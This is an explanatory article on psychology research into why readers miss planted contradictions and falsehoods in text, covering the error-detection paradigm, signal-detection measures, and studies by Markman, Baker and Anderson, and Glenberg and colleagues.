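# Why readers miss contradictions and false statements in text

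## Kinds of error and how detection is measured

Error detection in reading means noticing that a text contradicts itself or conflicts with something the reader knows. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by planting mistakes in short passages and counting how many readers report them, a method called the error-detection paradigm. Competent adults miss a large share of the mistakes even when asked to look for them. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) had people judge each sentence of some short stories against everything before it, and participants missed at least 40% of the contradictions in all three experiments. These misses matter to editors, peer reviewers, and now the many people who check documents written by language models.

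Planted mistakes come in several kinds. An invented museum notice can hold three of them:

> Admission to the harbour museum is free for everyone. The first room follows the ships in which Magellan crossed the Atlantic in 1492 and has a tank of sea water, which contains no salt. The café looks out over the quay. Adults pay eight euros at the door and children pay three.

The sentence about the entrance fee contradicts the opening one. This is an internal inconsistency, a conflict between two statements in the same text, and a reader can find it without knowing anything about the museum. The remark about salt is an external inconsistency, a conflict between the text and a fact about the world. Nothing else in the notice contradicts it, so only a reader who knows what sea water contains can detect it. The mention of Magellan is a distortion. Columbus made the crossing of 1492, and replacing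 him with another explorer of the same era makes the statement false but still plausible. Such distortions are also external inconsistencies, but they have their own name because the wrong word is so closely related to the right one. The best-known example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (in the Bible it is Noah), and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* calls questions of this kind "distorted".

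Errors in real texts can belong to more than one of these kinds. In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers (1988) used the term "factual contradiction" for two conflicting statements in a text, one of which is also a fact that the reader may know. If the museum notice had also mentioned salt drying on the glass of the tank, a reader could have caught the mistake from the text or from general knowledge. Such mixed cases make it harder to rank errors by difficulty. Vorstius, Radach and Lonigan (2013) report from earlier studies that internal inconsistencies are the hardest to detect. Vosniadou and her colleagues at first found a similar pattern, with children catching familiar falsehoods more easily than unfamiliar factual contradictions, but the difference disappeared in a second experiment that controlled for familiarity. That experiment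 had only 30 children, too few to show that the kinds are equally hard, but it suggests that the ranking depends partly on what readers already know.

Readers can also apply one test to a text and neglect another. *Neuroimaging Evidence of Comprehension Monitoring*, by Baker, Zeliger-Kandasamy and DeWyngaert, describes how people evaluate their understanding at the levels of words, syntax and meaning. At the level of meaning, they may check external consistency, internal consistency, or whether the statements cohere. A proofreader looking for misspellings, for example, may miss an error in meaning.

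### From reading two statements to reporting a conflict

Catching the conflict over the fee takes several steps. Calvo Valiente, Gómez López and colleagues (2024), in *Readers' Behavior during a Monitoring Task in English as a Foreign Language*, take three of them from Vosniadou's work. The reader must build a mental version of each statement, have both in mind at the same time, and compare them. In an experiment, the reader must then also decide to report the conflict.

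Encoding a statement means building a mental version of its content as well as taking in its words. *Coherence formation during narrative text processing* distinguishes three levels at which people represent a text: the exact wording, which fades quickly; the text base, a network of the ideas the text states; and the situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, which readers construct from the text base and their own knowledge. Many contradictions exist only in the situation model. In an example that *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* takes from earlier research, Mary is a strict vegetarian and a few sentences later orders a cheeseburger. The two sentences do not contradict each other word for word, so a reader who has not pictured Mary as someone who refuses meat has no conflict to notice. Similarly, someone who skims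 the first line of the museum notice as a general welcome will see nothing odd about the eight euros.

To notice a contradiction, a reader must have the earlier statement active in memory again when reading the later one, even if the earlier one was well encoded. Working memory holds little, and by the end of a paragraph the opening has usually dropped out of it. Experimenters exploit this limit by separating the two statements. Calvo Valiente and colleagues, for example, put five filler sentences between the statement that Earth would be extremely cold without the greenhouse effect and the statement that the effect must disappear to make the planet more habitable. A reader who doesn't recall the first statement has only the second to consider, and it may look acceptable on its own.

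Comparing statements can also require inference. In the greenhouse text, the reader has to infer that an extremely cold planet is a poor place to live. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, found that children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones they had to infer. According to Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, people judge whether a description is consistent by searching for one possibility in which every statement in it is true. A generous reader of the museum notice soon finds a possibility in which entry is free and the eight euros are for a special exhibition. This reader has encoded both sentences, held them together and compared them, but still reports no problem. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, had a similar problem with their own materials. They put an out-of-place sentence in a story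 about a church, but some children apparently decided that the teacher in it was at Sunday school, which made the sentence sensible.

Readers may also notice an error and not report it. Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether their sixth-graders had failed to detect the errors or had just failed to mention them. They collected twelve explanations for a missing report, and in several of these the child notices the problem but hesitates to criticise the experimenter, dismisses it as a slip by the writer, or waits for a later sentence to clear it up. College students give similar accounts. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, describe an earlier study in which students who had not identified a planted confusion had often explained it away or judged it too trivial to bother with. The wording of the question also affects what readers report.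 Winograd and Johnston asked each child a series of increasingly pointed questions after each story. In 22 readings, the child did not report the error in response to the first few questions, but in five of those the child named it when asked more bluntly whether any sentences did not fit. Those children may have noticed the error earlier, or the question may have prompted them to look for one for the first time.

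Researchers have tested what readers remember to find out which step fails most often, and their results differ. Vosniadou and her colleagues linked children's misses more to incomplete recall of the conflicting statements than to trouble comparing them. But the children Markman studied missed contradictions even though they remembered the information well when asked and had the logical ability to draw the inference. Adults may fail at either step. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements or neither, while others explained the conflict away.

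Frick and Schüler's first experiment allows a rough estimate of how often readers miss a contradiction because they failed to store the first statement. In one story, two men watch a card game in a park, and later one of them wants to return to the chess game. After all the stories, the researchers asked readers in a multiple-choice test which game it had been. Readers missed 44% of the conflicts in contradictory stories without pictures, but only about 22% of their later answers left out what the story had said first. Failure to store the first statement could therefore explain at most about half of the misses. However, the test may overstate what readers remembered, because the answer options named both games and readers could guess.

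In comprehension monitoring, readers check, as they read, whether the text makes sense and whether they have understood it. Baker and Anderson also include the repairs that follow, such as going back to an earlier sentence. Validation is the routine checking of new text against earlier text and the reader's knowledge. *More than true or false* describes it as taking place "without explicit intention and control". In the model that Frick and Schüler adopt, the words call up related information from memory, the mind links the two, and a simple match of features then determines whether they fit. These steps run automatically and may not finish until the reader is well into the next sentence.

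Readers can detect a problem in a text without becoming aware of it, and they often slow down at a contradiction that they fail to report. *The Process and Product of Coherence Monitoring in Young Readers* (Currie, Francey and colleagues) therefore distinguishes measures of process, such as the time a child spends on each sentence, from measures of product, such as whether the child says afterwards that the text made sense.

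### Hits, false alarms and the reader's threshold

The number of errors a reader detects depends on how well the reader tells faulty text from sound text and how readily the reader objects to any text. A simple count of detected errors can't separate these two factors. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates them by using responses to both faulty and sound passages. The hit rate is the share of faulty passages that a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages that the same reader wrongly flags.

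*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out the reasoning for vision, and it carries over to reading. Every passage gives the reader some evidence that something is wrong. Sound passages do so too, because clumsy phrasing or a moment's inattention can feel like an error. Faulty passages give more evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader has to choose a threshold above which to object. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of their common standard deviation. Response bias, written c, expresses where the reader has put the threshold. *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* gives the standard formulas:

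d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. A d′ of 0 means the reader flags sound and faulty passages equally often. The value of c is positive for readers who are reluctant to flag passages and negative for those who flag them readily.

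Suppose that reader A flags 60% of the faulty passages and 20% of the sound ones. Then d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10, and c is −0.5 × (0.253 − 0.842), or about +0.29. Reader B flags 80% of the faulty passages and 40% of the sound ones, so d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), again about 1.10, and c is about −0.29. The equal d′ values mean that B discriminates no better than A, and B's lower c means that B flags passages more readily. If B became as cautious as A, B's rates would match A's. A reader C, with B's hit rate and A's false-alarm rate, would discriminate better than either.

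| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

A study that reported only hits would rank B equal to C and above A. A person who objected to every passage without reading any would score 100%. Currie and colleagues guarded against this by including sound passages. Of the 18 passages of each type that a child read, 12 held a contradiction and 6 did not. A child who always answered that the text made no sense would have been right on two thirds of them, but wrong on all six sound passages, which would have revealed the strategy.

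B's habit of objecting more often isn't necessarily a fault. In a document of 100 sentences, 10 of them wrong, A would raise 24 objections and find six of the errors, while B would raise 44 and find eight. Whether finding two more errors justifies 20 more objections depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

In Frick and Schüler's first experiment, readers flagged 56% to 58% of the contradictory target sentences and 4% to 5% of the matching sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8 to 2.0 and a c of about +0.75. The readers were cautious, which was reasonable because each judged about 300 sentences and only ten held a planted contradiction. If the evidence for both kinds of sentence follows normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the same readers with a neutral threshold would have caught a little over 80% of the contradictions but also flagged 16% to 18% of the sound sentences.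 This calculation is only approximate because it treats 180 people as one average reader. Still, a good part of what looks like failure to notice in the 40% figure may be reluctance to object.

Seven of those 180 people called every sentence in every story consistent. Their answers don't show whether they noticed nothing or never felt sure enough to press the other key. The formulas also fail in such cases, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers have to adjust the rates first. *Associative memory advantage in grapheme-color synesthetes*, for example, raises a false-alarm rate of zero to 1%. The choice of adjustment matters a good deal when there are few passages. A reader with 60% hits and no false alarms in ten sound passages gets a d′ of 2.58 under that rule, but 1.90 under another common rule, which counts zero false alarms as half of one.

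Some experiments don't allow this calculation because they included no passages without errors. All four of Winograd and Johnston's stories contained a planted error. Five of the nine good readers mentioned all four errors, compared with two of the eleven poor readers. The good readers may have understood more, or they may have been more willing to find fault. We can't tell which, because without error-free stories there is no false-alarm rate.

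## Contradictions planted in school and college texts

The error-detection paradigm grew out of research on metacognition, a person's knowledge and control of their own thinking. In the 1970s, several psychologists gave children faulty material and watched for complaints, to find out whether children realise when they have failed to understand something. According to Winograd and Johnston, Danner used disorganised passages in 1976 and Markman used incomplete instructions in 1977. Markman then planted contradictions in essays, and other researchers soon tried similar materials on adults.

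Some of the essays in *Realizing That You Don't Understand* contained an explicit contradiction, while in others the children had to infer it. In an invented essay with an explicit contradiction, a mountain lake never freezes, yet a few sentences later children skate across its ice every January. In an implicit version, the water stays at ten degrees all winter and the children still skate. To notice this contradiction, a reader has to work out that water at ten degrees isn't frozen. The children in Markman's study did worse with implicit contradictions, but even the 12-year-olds accepted a sizable share of essays in which the contradiction seemed obvious. They were generally willing to question the experimenter, so politeness can't explain much of this.

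Markman proposed in *Realizing That You Don't Understand* that how much inference a text demands and what standard a child judges it by both affect whether the child notices a problem. In follow-up experiments, she had children repeat sentences aloud so that both conflicting statements would be in working memory at once. If children had missed contradictions only because they no longer had one statement in mind, this should have enabled them to notice the contradictions. She also warned children that something was wrong with an essay, to make them evaluate it more carefully. From all the experiments, she concluded that third to sixth graders can carry out mental steps that they don't carry out unprompted.

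If she is right, a warning should help by getting children to do what they already can. Some evidence supports this. Winograd and Johnston report that in Markman's 1977 study, children detected more problems when she explicitly told them to look for one. In a series of experiments with children aged 7 to 10, *How Reader and Task Characteristics Influence Young Readers’ Comprehension Monitoring* (Ammi, 2015) found that they read more carefully after learning that the texts might contain errors, but still had the most trouble with internal inconsistencies.

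### Students who repair what they read

Baker (1979), in *Comprehension monitoring*, tried the method on college students. Each student read six expository passages, each with a misleading logical connective, an ambiguous reference or an inconsistent fact. The students expected discussion questions and knew nothing about the planted confusions. Baker first asked questions that required them to recall the faulty parts. She then told them the passages contained confusing sections and asked them to find these, rereading if necessary. They correctly identified only 38% of the confusions.

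This is a low figure for people who knew there was something to find and could look back at the text. The students' recall and comments showed that many had repaired problems they didn't report, either by drawing an inference that removed the problem or by giving the passage a meaning Baker had not intended. Suppose a passage reads: "The harvest was excellent; nevertheless, the farmers ate well that winter." A reader may take "nevertheless" to mean "so" and later recall that the farmers ate well because of the harvest. This reader has probably understood what the writer meant, but would do badly at finding errors.

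The 38% figure covers all three kinds of confusion, so it can't serve as a detection rate for contradictions. It also needs careful interpretation because of how Baker's students described the misleading connectives. They found the right place but reported that the ideas in the two clauses were inconsistent, without identifying the connective as the cause.

The evidence for repairs also has a weakness. The students explained their reactions after Baker had told them about the confusions, and they could easily have invented plausible repairs by then. Baker and Anderson saw this problem and designed their 1981 experiment to record what students did while reading.

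### Three passages of world history

Baker and Anderson wrote three-paragraph passages about the Incas, the early Muslims and the Byzantines, and planted contradictions in the middle paragraph. The consistent version of one such paragraph begins with the great affluence of early Muslim society, then describes control of the trade routes, successful private industries, a wealthy textile industry under independent ownership, and flourishing agriculture. To contradict the main point, Baker and Anderson changed "affluence" to "poverty" in the first sentence, which then conflicted with nearly everything after it. To contradict a detail, they changed "independent" to "government" in the fourth sentence, which then conflicted only with the sentence before it.

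The participants were 90 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The researchers lost the data of three students and filled the gaps with group averages. Each student read one passage with a contradictory main point, one with a contradictory detail and one with neither. The sentences appeared one at a time on a computer screen, and each disappeared when the next came up. Students moved forward at their own pace and could press a key to go back one sentence or to the top of the paragraph. All expected questions about the content. The researchers also told half of them to check each paragraph for conflicting statements and make a mental note of any they found.

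After each passage, the students answered multiple-choice questions about it. At the end of the session, they saw the middle paragraphs again with the sentences numbered 1 to 5. For each paragraph, they chose the number of the sentence that contained the inconsistency, or 6 if there was none.

| Version of the paragraph | Time on second sentence | Time on fourth sentence | Correct choice at the end |
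|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory main point | 10.66 s | 7.80 s | 66% |
| Contradictory detail | 6.80 s | 9.21 s | 62% |
| No planted contradiction | 7.39 s | 6.26 s | 68% |

Students spent longer on the sentence where a conflict first became apparent. For the main point, this was the second sentence, because "poverty" conflicts with nothing until the trade routes are mentioned. That sentence had the same wording in every version, so harder words can't explain the extra three seconds students spent on it. After reading it, some students also went straight back to the first sentence to check, 31% when the main point was contradictory and 7.5% when it was sound. For the detail, the figures were 16% and 6%.

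The multiple-choice answers also hint at silent repair. Asked about the early Muslim economy, for example, students could choose "very poor", "highly successful", two irrelevant options, or a statement that the paragraph did not settle the question. Across the three passages, when the main point was contradictory, 41% chose the answer that matched the planted word and 32% chose the answer that matched the rest of the paragraph. The results were almost the same when a detail was contradictory. Students whose answer matched the rest of the paragraph may have corrected the text in their heads, or may never have taken in the planted word. Those who chose the planted word may have missed the conflict, or may have noticed it and given the answer they thought was expected. Whatever they chose, students took an average of three to five seconds longer to answer questions about contradictory material.

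About a third of the final choices were wrong, even though the students now knew that some paragraphs contained inconsistencies and had only five sentences to search. Of the students who correctly identified a contradiction, 64% said they had noticed it on first reading if it concerned the main point, and 63% if it concerned a detail. Multiplying these figures by the identification rates gives the share of all planted contradictions noticed during normal reading, which was only about 42% for main points and 39% for details.

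Only 25% of the students made the correct choice for all three passages. That is close to the 28% expected by chance if every student had the same 66%, 62% and 68% chances of success and success on one passage had no bearing on the next. Baker and Anderson had hoped to profile the successful reader but could not. Only 16% of students spent extra time on both kinds of contradiction, and those who slowed down at a contradiction were no more likely to identify it later. The experiment gives no evidence of stable differences in skill between readers, though three passages per person are too few to rule them out.

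The warning made no difference to reading times, looking back or detection. Baker and Anderson suggest that everyone was already reading carefully because they expected a test. This is plausible, but with about 45 students in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The result also leaves open whether a warning would help people who are reading casually.

### Students who objected to sound paragraphs

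In the main experiment, the computer recorded only the number of the chosen sentence, so a student could have picked the right sentence for the wrong reason. To check for this, Baker and Anderson gave 36 students at another university the middle paragraphs on paper. They circled the number of the faulty sentence, underlined the offending words and explained what was wrong.

The students circled the correct sentence for 74% of the contradictory main points and 61% of the contradictory details, much as in the main experiment. All but four of their explanations matched the sentences they circled. But when a paragraph contained no planted contradiction, only 29% of the students said so (27% according to the table of results). The rest objected to something, whereas only 32% had objected to such a paragraph in the main experiment.

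Students objected to sound paragraphs more often than they found the planted detail in faulty ones, so an objection alone was very weak evidence that a paragraph was faulty. Still, the hits don't seem to have been luck. If students had chosen a sentence at random whenever they objected, only about one in seven of their choices would have landed on the planted error, and the explanations show that most students understood the conflict.

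Many of the objections to sound paragraphs had some basis, however. Several students remarked that early Muslim society had no serfs or poor peasants, both of which appeared in the sample paragraph. They were checking the text against their own knowledge, but Baker and Anderson had ensured only that the paragraph was internally consistent. The researchers suggest that many students looked first for an internal inconsistency and turned to external ones when they found none. This would explain why the second group raised more than twice as many objections to sound paragraphs without finding many more of the planted errors. If these students had just been readier to object, they should have found more of the planted errors too. Having to explain their answers may have made them stricter, but they also came from a different university, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

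The false-alarm rate in such a study therefore depends on which parts of the text the experimenter considers sound. If a reader flags a real historical mistake that the experimenter overlooked, it counts as a false alarm.

### Failing to represent or failing to compare

Results conflict on what children remember, so it remains unclear why they miss contradictions. In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, Vosniadou and her colleagues analysed recall by 80 first-, third- and fifth-graders and then by another 30 children. They linked missed contradictions more to incomplete recall than to trouble comparing statements, so they recommended paying more attention to the conditions that help children represent a text mentally.

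The children Markman tested, by contrast, remembered the statements well. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers tested memory. Markman questioned the children about the information, and a specific question can help a child recall a statement they would leave out of a retelling, so the same child could produce both results.

Recall tests also come after reading, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A reader might miss a contradiction because they didn't remember one of the statements, or might forget a statement because they had already read the text in a way that removed the conflict. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* uses a model of comprehension in which readers give important statements more weight than minor ones. It proposes that readers who miss contradictions do this to excess, and so trust their overall interpretation or prior beliefs more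 than the text. If so, a strong first impression could keep readers from remembering a conflicting statement, or distort it so that it no longer conflicts.

Two other findings suggest that forgetting alone does not explain why readers miss contradictions. Baker and Anderson's students had the numbered paragraph available when they searched for the error, and about a third of their choices were still wrong. Ammi found only a weak relation between children's working memory capacity and their ability to monitor their comprehension, and suspects that they have trouble building a detailed situation model. The evidence fits Vosniadou's explanation best if representing a statement means working out what it implies as well as remembering it. Markman's children may have remembered a statement such as "the water stays at ten degrees" without thinking of the water as unfrozen. They could draw such inferences,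 but nothing in the task made them do so while reading.

### Objections to planting errors

Winograd and Johnston came to criticize the method after using it themselves. They suspected that poor readers miss errors because they don't call up the right background knowledge. So before some of the stories, they showed their sixth-graders a picture of two children approaching a church or a circus and asked what the two might see inside. This had no significant effect on error detection. The researchers were surprised that so many children failed to mention blatant errors, such as a sentence about a dish falling off the dinner table in the middle of a visit to the circus. They were reluctant to conclude that sixth-graders can't monitor their own comprehension, so they examined the method instead.

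They considered the ambiguity of a missing report the method's most serious limitation. One way to address it is to measure behaviour during reading as well. Zabrucky and Ratner (1986), in *Children's Comprehension Monitoring and Recall of Inconsistent Stories*, found that third- and sixth-graders both slowed down at inconsistencies, although the sixth-graders reported more of them. *Effects of Reading Ability on Children's Comprehension Evaluation and Regulation* describes the same pattern for poor and good readers in sixth grade.

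Researchers can also give readers a way to report that they resolved an apparent contradiction by inference. In *Individual Differences in College Students’ Processing of Apparently Contradictory Text* (2020), 115 students sorted 45 short passages into consistent ones, blatantly inconsistent ones and ones that an inference could resolve. Neither remedy makes the older studies valid measures of whether readers notice contradictions. But Winograd and Johnston accept that the paradigm works well for measuring whether readers can report errors openly, as editors and peer reviewers must.

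Readers may also have a different purpose from the experimenter. Some of Baker's students in 1979 said they had been reading for the main ideas and felt they had understood the passage even though one sentence didn't fit. It seems unfair to call this a failure of comprehension. Winograd and Johnston suggest telling readers what to check. *Children's ability to adjust their standards for evaluating comprehension* reports an experiment that did this with 144 children aged 8 and 10. Before listening to the essays, one group heard examples of false statements, another heard examples of inconsistencies, and a third was told only that some essays contained problems. In Baker and Anderson's final task, every student knew that the aim was to find an inconsistency, which removed most of the doubt about purpose. Differences in purpose can explain why students missed contradictions on first reading,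 but they don't explain well why a third of the choices in that final task were still wrong.

Another difficulty is that planted errors vary in kind, size and position. Winograd and Johnston list eight categories, from spelling mistakes to missing information, and cite Baker's finding that students noticed errors more often when they were high in the structure of a text. In their own results, leaving out one unsuitable story, in which some children imagined a Sunday school, raises the share of good readers who mentioned every error from 56% to 88%, and that of poor readers from 18% to 45%. Baker and Anderson removed much of this variation by changing a single word, keeping its length similar, and putting each type of error in the same position in every passage. The altered main points and details still differed in position and in the number of sentences they contradicted, so the researchers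 analysed the two separately.

Some children in Winograd and Johnston's interviews became impatient with the repetitive follow-up questions, and the more specific questions may have changed how they approached the next story. Detection improved in the second session, but this could also be because the children felt more at ease by then. The scoring treated each question as an equal step, which is hard to justify, but a simpler three-point score gave similar results. Baker and Anderson avoided repeated questioning about errors by having readers search for them only after finishing all the passages. However, readers answered multiple-choice questions before the search, which may have drawn their attention to some of the conflicts.

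The last objection, for which Winograd and Johnston cite Nisbett and Wilson, is that people have little direct access to their higher mental processes and often report whatever cause seems plausible. *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader* (Baker, 1989) reviews mixed evidence on this. In one study, students said they used many reading strategies that an observer rarely saw. In another, many students who had underlined the text did not mention it. Baker still finds that reports and behaviour often agree well enough to make the reports worth collecting.

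For error detection, the objection applies to some answers more than others. Readers need no insight into their own thinking to choose the sentence that contradicts the rest of a paragraph, and the experimenter can check their choice against the text. They do need such insight to say when they noticed the contradiction. Baker and Anderson could partly check these reports against the computer's records. Among students who had looked back immediately and later identified the contradiction, 94% said they had noticed it during reading if it concerned the main point, and 92% if it concerned a detail.

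## Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

When two conflicting statements are several sentences apart, readers may miss the conflict because they no longer remember the first statement clearly. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, largely ruled out this explanation by putting the two statements in neighbouring sentences at the end of a short text. Students could see the whole text and were told to search for contradictions. In the hardest condition, they still missed 62% of them, and most of the students who missed one claimed to have understood the text.

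An illusion of knowing is the mistaken belief that one has understood something. The three psychologists thought they had seen it in their own students, some of whom were baffled when they did badly in exams they had felt ready for. Some of those students could have been feigning bafflement to save face, so the psychologists looked for a way to produce the illusion in the laboratory. They counted an illusion whenever a reader missed a planted contradiction and rated their own understanding highly.

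### First attempts with a long text

Two unpublished pilot studies used a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, our tendency to see an object as the same size whether it is near or far. Rows of asterisks set off three key passages, one early, one in the middle and one late. After each passage, readers rated how certain they were that they had understood it. A sentence in the late passage contradicted something readers could infer from the earlier text. To invent an example, if the earlier text explained that people allow for distance when they judge size, the late passage might state that someone who can't judge distance will judge size just as well.

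In the first pilot, all 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood the early passage. The figure was 67% for the middle passage and 92% for the late passage, which contained the contradiction.

Perhaps the readers were too polite to admit confusion, or rated the late passage without relating it to the rest. For the second pilot, Glenberg and colleagues therefore told readers that the text existed in several versions, some easy and some difficult, and asked them to rate each passage in relation to what came before it. This time 63% were confident about the early passage and 47% about the middle one, but 95% about the late one. In interviews afterwards, nobody said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it.

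About half the readers weren't confident that they had followed the middle passage, and people who haven't understood the earlier text can't be expected to see that a later sentence conflicts with it. Glenberg and colleagues accept this as an explanation of why readers missed the contradiction, but they are interested in the fact that 95% missed it and felt sure of their understanding anyway. Their point is fair, but the pilots then show more about confidence than about detection, since a reader who never drew the inference had no conflict to detect.

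### One paragraph or three

In the main experiment, the text stated both halves of the contradiction explicitly. The researchers wrote three short texts, about the Black Death in medieval England, devaluation and inflation, and politics in the media. The last paragraph of each could stand alone, and its final sentence had one consistent version and two contradictory ones.

The paragraph on politics begins with the claim that American voters are becoming hard to predict. It then describes opinion polls in which people keep switching party and candidate for no clear reason. The sound version ends with the suggestion that confusion, which puts people off politics, may explain these erratic changes. One contradictory version is nearly identical, except that confusion explains "this stability" in people's opinions. In the other, confusion may put people off politics and so make their opinions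 more stable. Both endings contradict the polls described in the sentence before.

The 94 participants were psychology students at the University of Wisconsin. Half of them read only these final paragraphs, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. Each student read one text without a contradiction and one of each contradictory kind. They worked at their own pace and expected a test on the content. Before they began, an experimenter read a practice text aloud and pointed out its two contradictions. When students found a contradiction, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict. They then rated their understanding of the text from 1 (very little) to 4 (very well).

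The table gives the results for the contradictory texts. Each row covers 47 students. The label "given" means the "this stability" type of ending, and "new" means the "more stable" type.

| Length of text | Contradictory information | Found | Missed | Missed, with a rating of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | given | 42 (89%) | 5 (11%) | 3 (6.4%) |
| One paragraph | new | 32 (68%) | 15 (32%) | 7 (14.9%) |
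| Three paragraphs | given | 30 (64%) | 17 (36%) | 11 (23.4%) |
| Three paragraphs | new | 18 (38%) | 29 (62%) | 24 (51.1%) |

Both the extra paragraphs and the "new" type of ending increased illusions. The paper contradicts itself about the endings. One sentence summarising the results says that "given" information increased the frequency of illusions, but the abstract, the table and the statistical tests all show the opposite. The discussion also says, incorrectly, that students failed to detect up to 51% of the contradictions. That is the share they missed while rating their understanding highly, and the total share they missed was 62%.

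The added paragraphs had a large effect, considering that the two conflicting sentences were unchanged and still adjacent. Glenberg and colleagues had predicted this effect because they suppose that readers of an expository text aim for coherence, and achieve it by connecting each new piece of information to something they already have in mind. After a single paragraph, readers have little to connect the last sentence to except the sentence before it, and trying to connect the two exposes the conflict. Three paragraphs give them more options. Someone who has just read about the confusing flood of political news, for example, can connect the last sentence's remark about confused voters to that and miss the conflict.

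A simpler explanation is that the students had more text to search. In the text on politics, the two extra paragraphs raise the number of sentences from three to ten. A student who compared every sentence with every other would have 3 pairs to check in the short version and 45 in the long one. Even a student who compared only neighbouring sentences would have nine pairs instead of two, and would probably give each pair less attention. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the researchers' own. Adding two paragraphs on an unrelated subject might separate them, because the students would have more to search but nothing sensible to connect the final sentence to.

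The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that students were more reluctant to object to longer texts. With more sentences to check, students might have reported only blatant conflicts to avoid false alarms. They would then have objected to a smaller share of the long sound texts than of the short ones, but they objected to 30% of the long ones and 17% of the short ones. Longer texts offer more chances for a false alarm, so a fairer comparison counts only objections to the last two sentences. Students objected to those sentences in 19% of the long texts and 15% of the short ones.

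These rates and the share of contradictions found give an estimate of sensitivity (d′). With one paragraph, students found 79% of the contradictions, for a d′ of about 1.8. With three, they found 51%, for a d′ of about 0.9. The threshold for objecting, measured from the average sound text, hardly changed (1.04 standard deviations with one paragraph and 0.87 with three). These estimates are rough because they rest on only seven and nine false alarms, and because a hit required the right pair of sentences and an explanation, while any objection to either of the last two sentences counted as a false alarm. Still, they suggest that the added text made the contradictions harder to tell from sound sentences.

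The researchers also considered whether the longer texts had turned some careful readers into careless ones. If each student were either careful or careless, most should have had an illusion on both contradictory texts or on neither. Among the 47 students with long texts, 18 had no illusion, 23 had one and 6 had two. If illusions on the two texts were independent, we would expect about 18, 24 and 6 from the rates in the table. Like Baker and Anderson's results, these show no sign of a distinct group of good detectors, although two texts per person is very little evidence.

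The paragraph effect may not hold for every kind of reading. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that their true-or-false test encouraged students to settle for each sentence fitting its neighbours. Students expecting to write an essay might have used the introductory paragraphs to work out how the whole argument fitted together, and the extra text could then have helped them find the contradiction, but the researchers did not test this.

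### Information presented as given or as new

The two types of contradictory ending present the wrong information differently. In one, the writer refers to "this stability", and the word "this" implies that the reader already knows about the stability from the earlier text. Linguists call such information given. In the other, the writer concludes that confusion makes opinions more stable, which presents the stability as new information.

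Glenberg and colleagues built on a 1974 theory by Haviland and Clark, in which readers use grammatical cues to divide a sentence into given and new parts. They search memory for what the given part refers to, then add the new part to it. A reader who meets "this stability" searches for an earlier mention of stability, finds voters who keep changing their minds, and notices the contradiction. Readers don't search for an earlier mention of information presented as new, so they can miss a contradiction in the new part.

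The results fit this account. Of the 31 students who had an illusion on just one of their two contradictory texts, 24 had it on the text with new information. In five of the six combinations of topic and length, illusions were 12 to 38 percentage points more common when the text had new information, and in the sixth they were one point less common.

However, the two types of ending also differ in how easily a reader can reconcile them with the rest of the text. In the paragraph on devaluation, a cheaper dollar has increased foreign demand for American goods. In the given version, manufacturers then raise prices because of "this limited foreign demand", which is hard to make sense of. In the new version, manufacturers cut their stocks, deliveries take longer, and this limits foreign demand. A reader could reasonably assume that demand rose at first and was then limited by slow deliveries.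 In the new version of the Black Death text, the plague has left landlords with far fewer serfs, but it has also broken the feudal bond and created a class of mobile workers, so more workers are available. A reader can reconcile this too, because the number of free workers can rise while the number of serfs falls.

Some of the students who missed the new contradictions may therefore have read those passages sensibly. To isolate the effect of grammar, an experiment would need endings that contradict the earlier text equally strongly and differ only in whether the grammar marks the information as given or new. Presenting an error as given also seems unlikely to expose it every time, since later studies have found that readers often miss false information when a sentence presupposes it, as the question about Moses and the Ark does.

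### Confidence without checking

Failing to match two statements explains why a reader misses a contradiction, but not why the same reader feels confident. If people actively and accurately checked their understanding as they read, illusions should be rare. Glenberg and colleagues therefore propose that most of the time readers don't check this way, and instead assume they understand until some part of the process fails and produces an error signal. An unfamiliar technical term produces a signal, and so does a phrase like "this stability" when the reader can't find what it refers to. Without a signal, readers keep assuming they understand and rate their understanding highly.

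Such a default would save effort, because a reader can keep reading until a signal comes and needs no separate process for judging comprehension. It would also usually be right, because most texts on familiar subjects make sense. The researchers expect it to fail most in subjects that are new to the reader, where failure harms students most.

This proposal came after the results, and the ratings in the same experiment don't support it very well. Students who found a contradiction must have received an error signal, so they should have been less confident than those who noticed nothing. But they were more confident. In the combined published counts for all four conditions, students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases in which they had found the contradiction and in 68% of those in which they had missed it.

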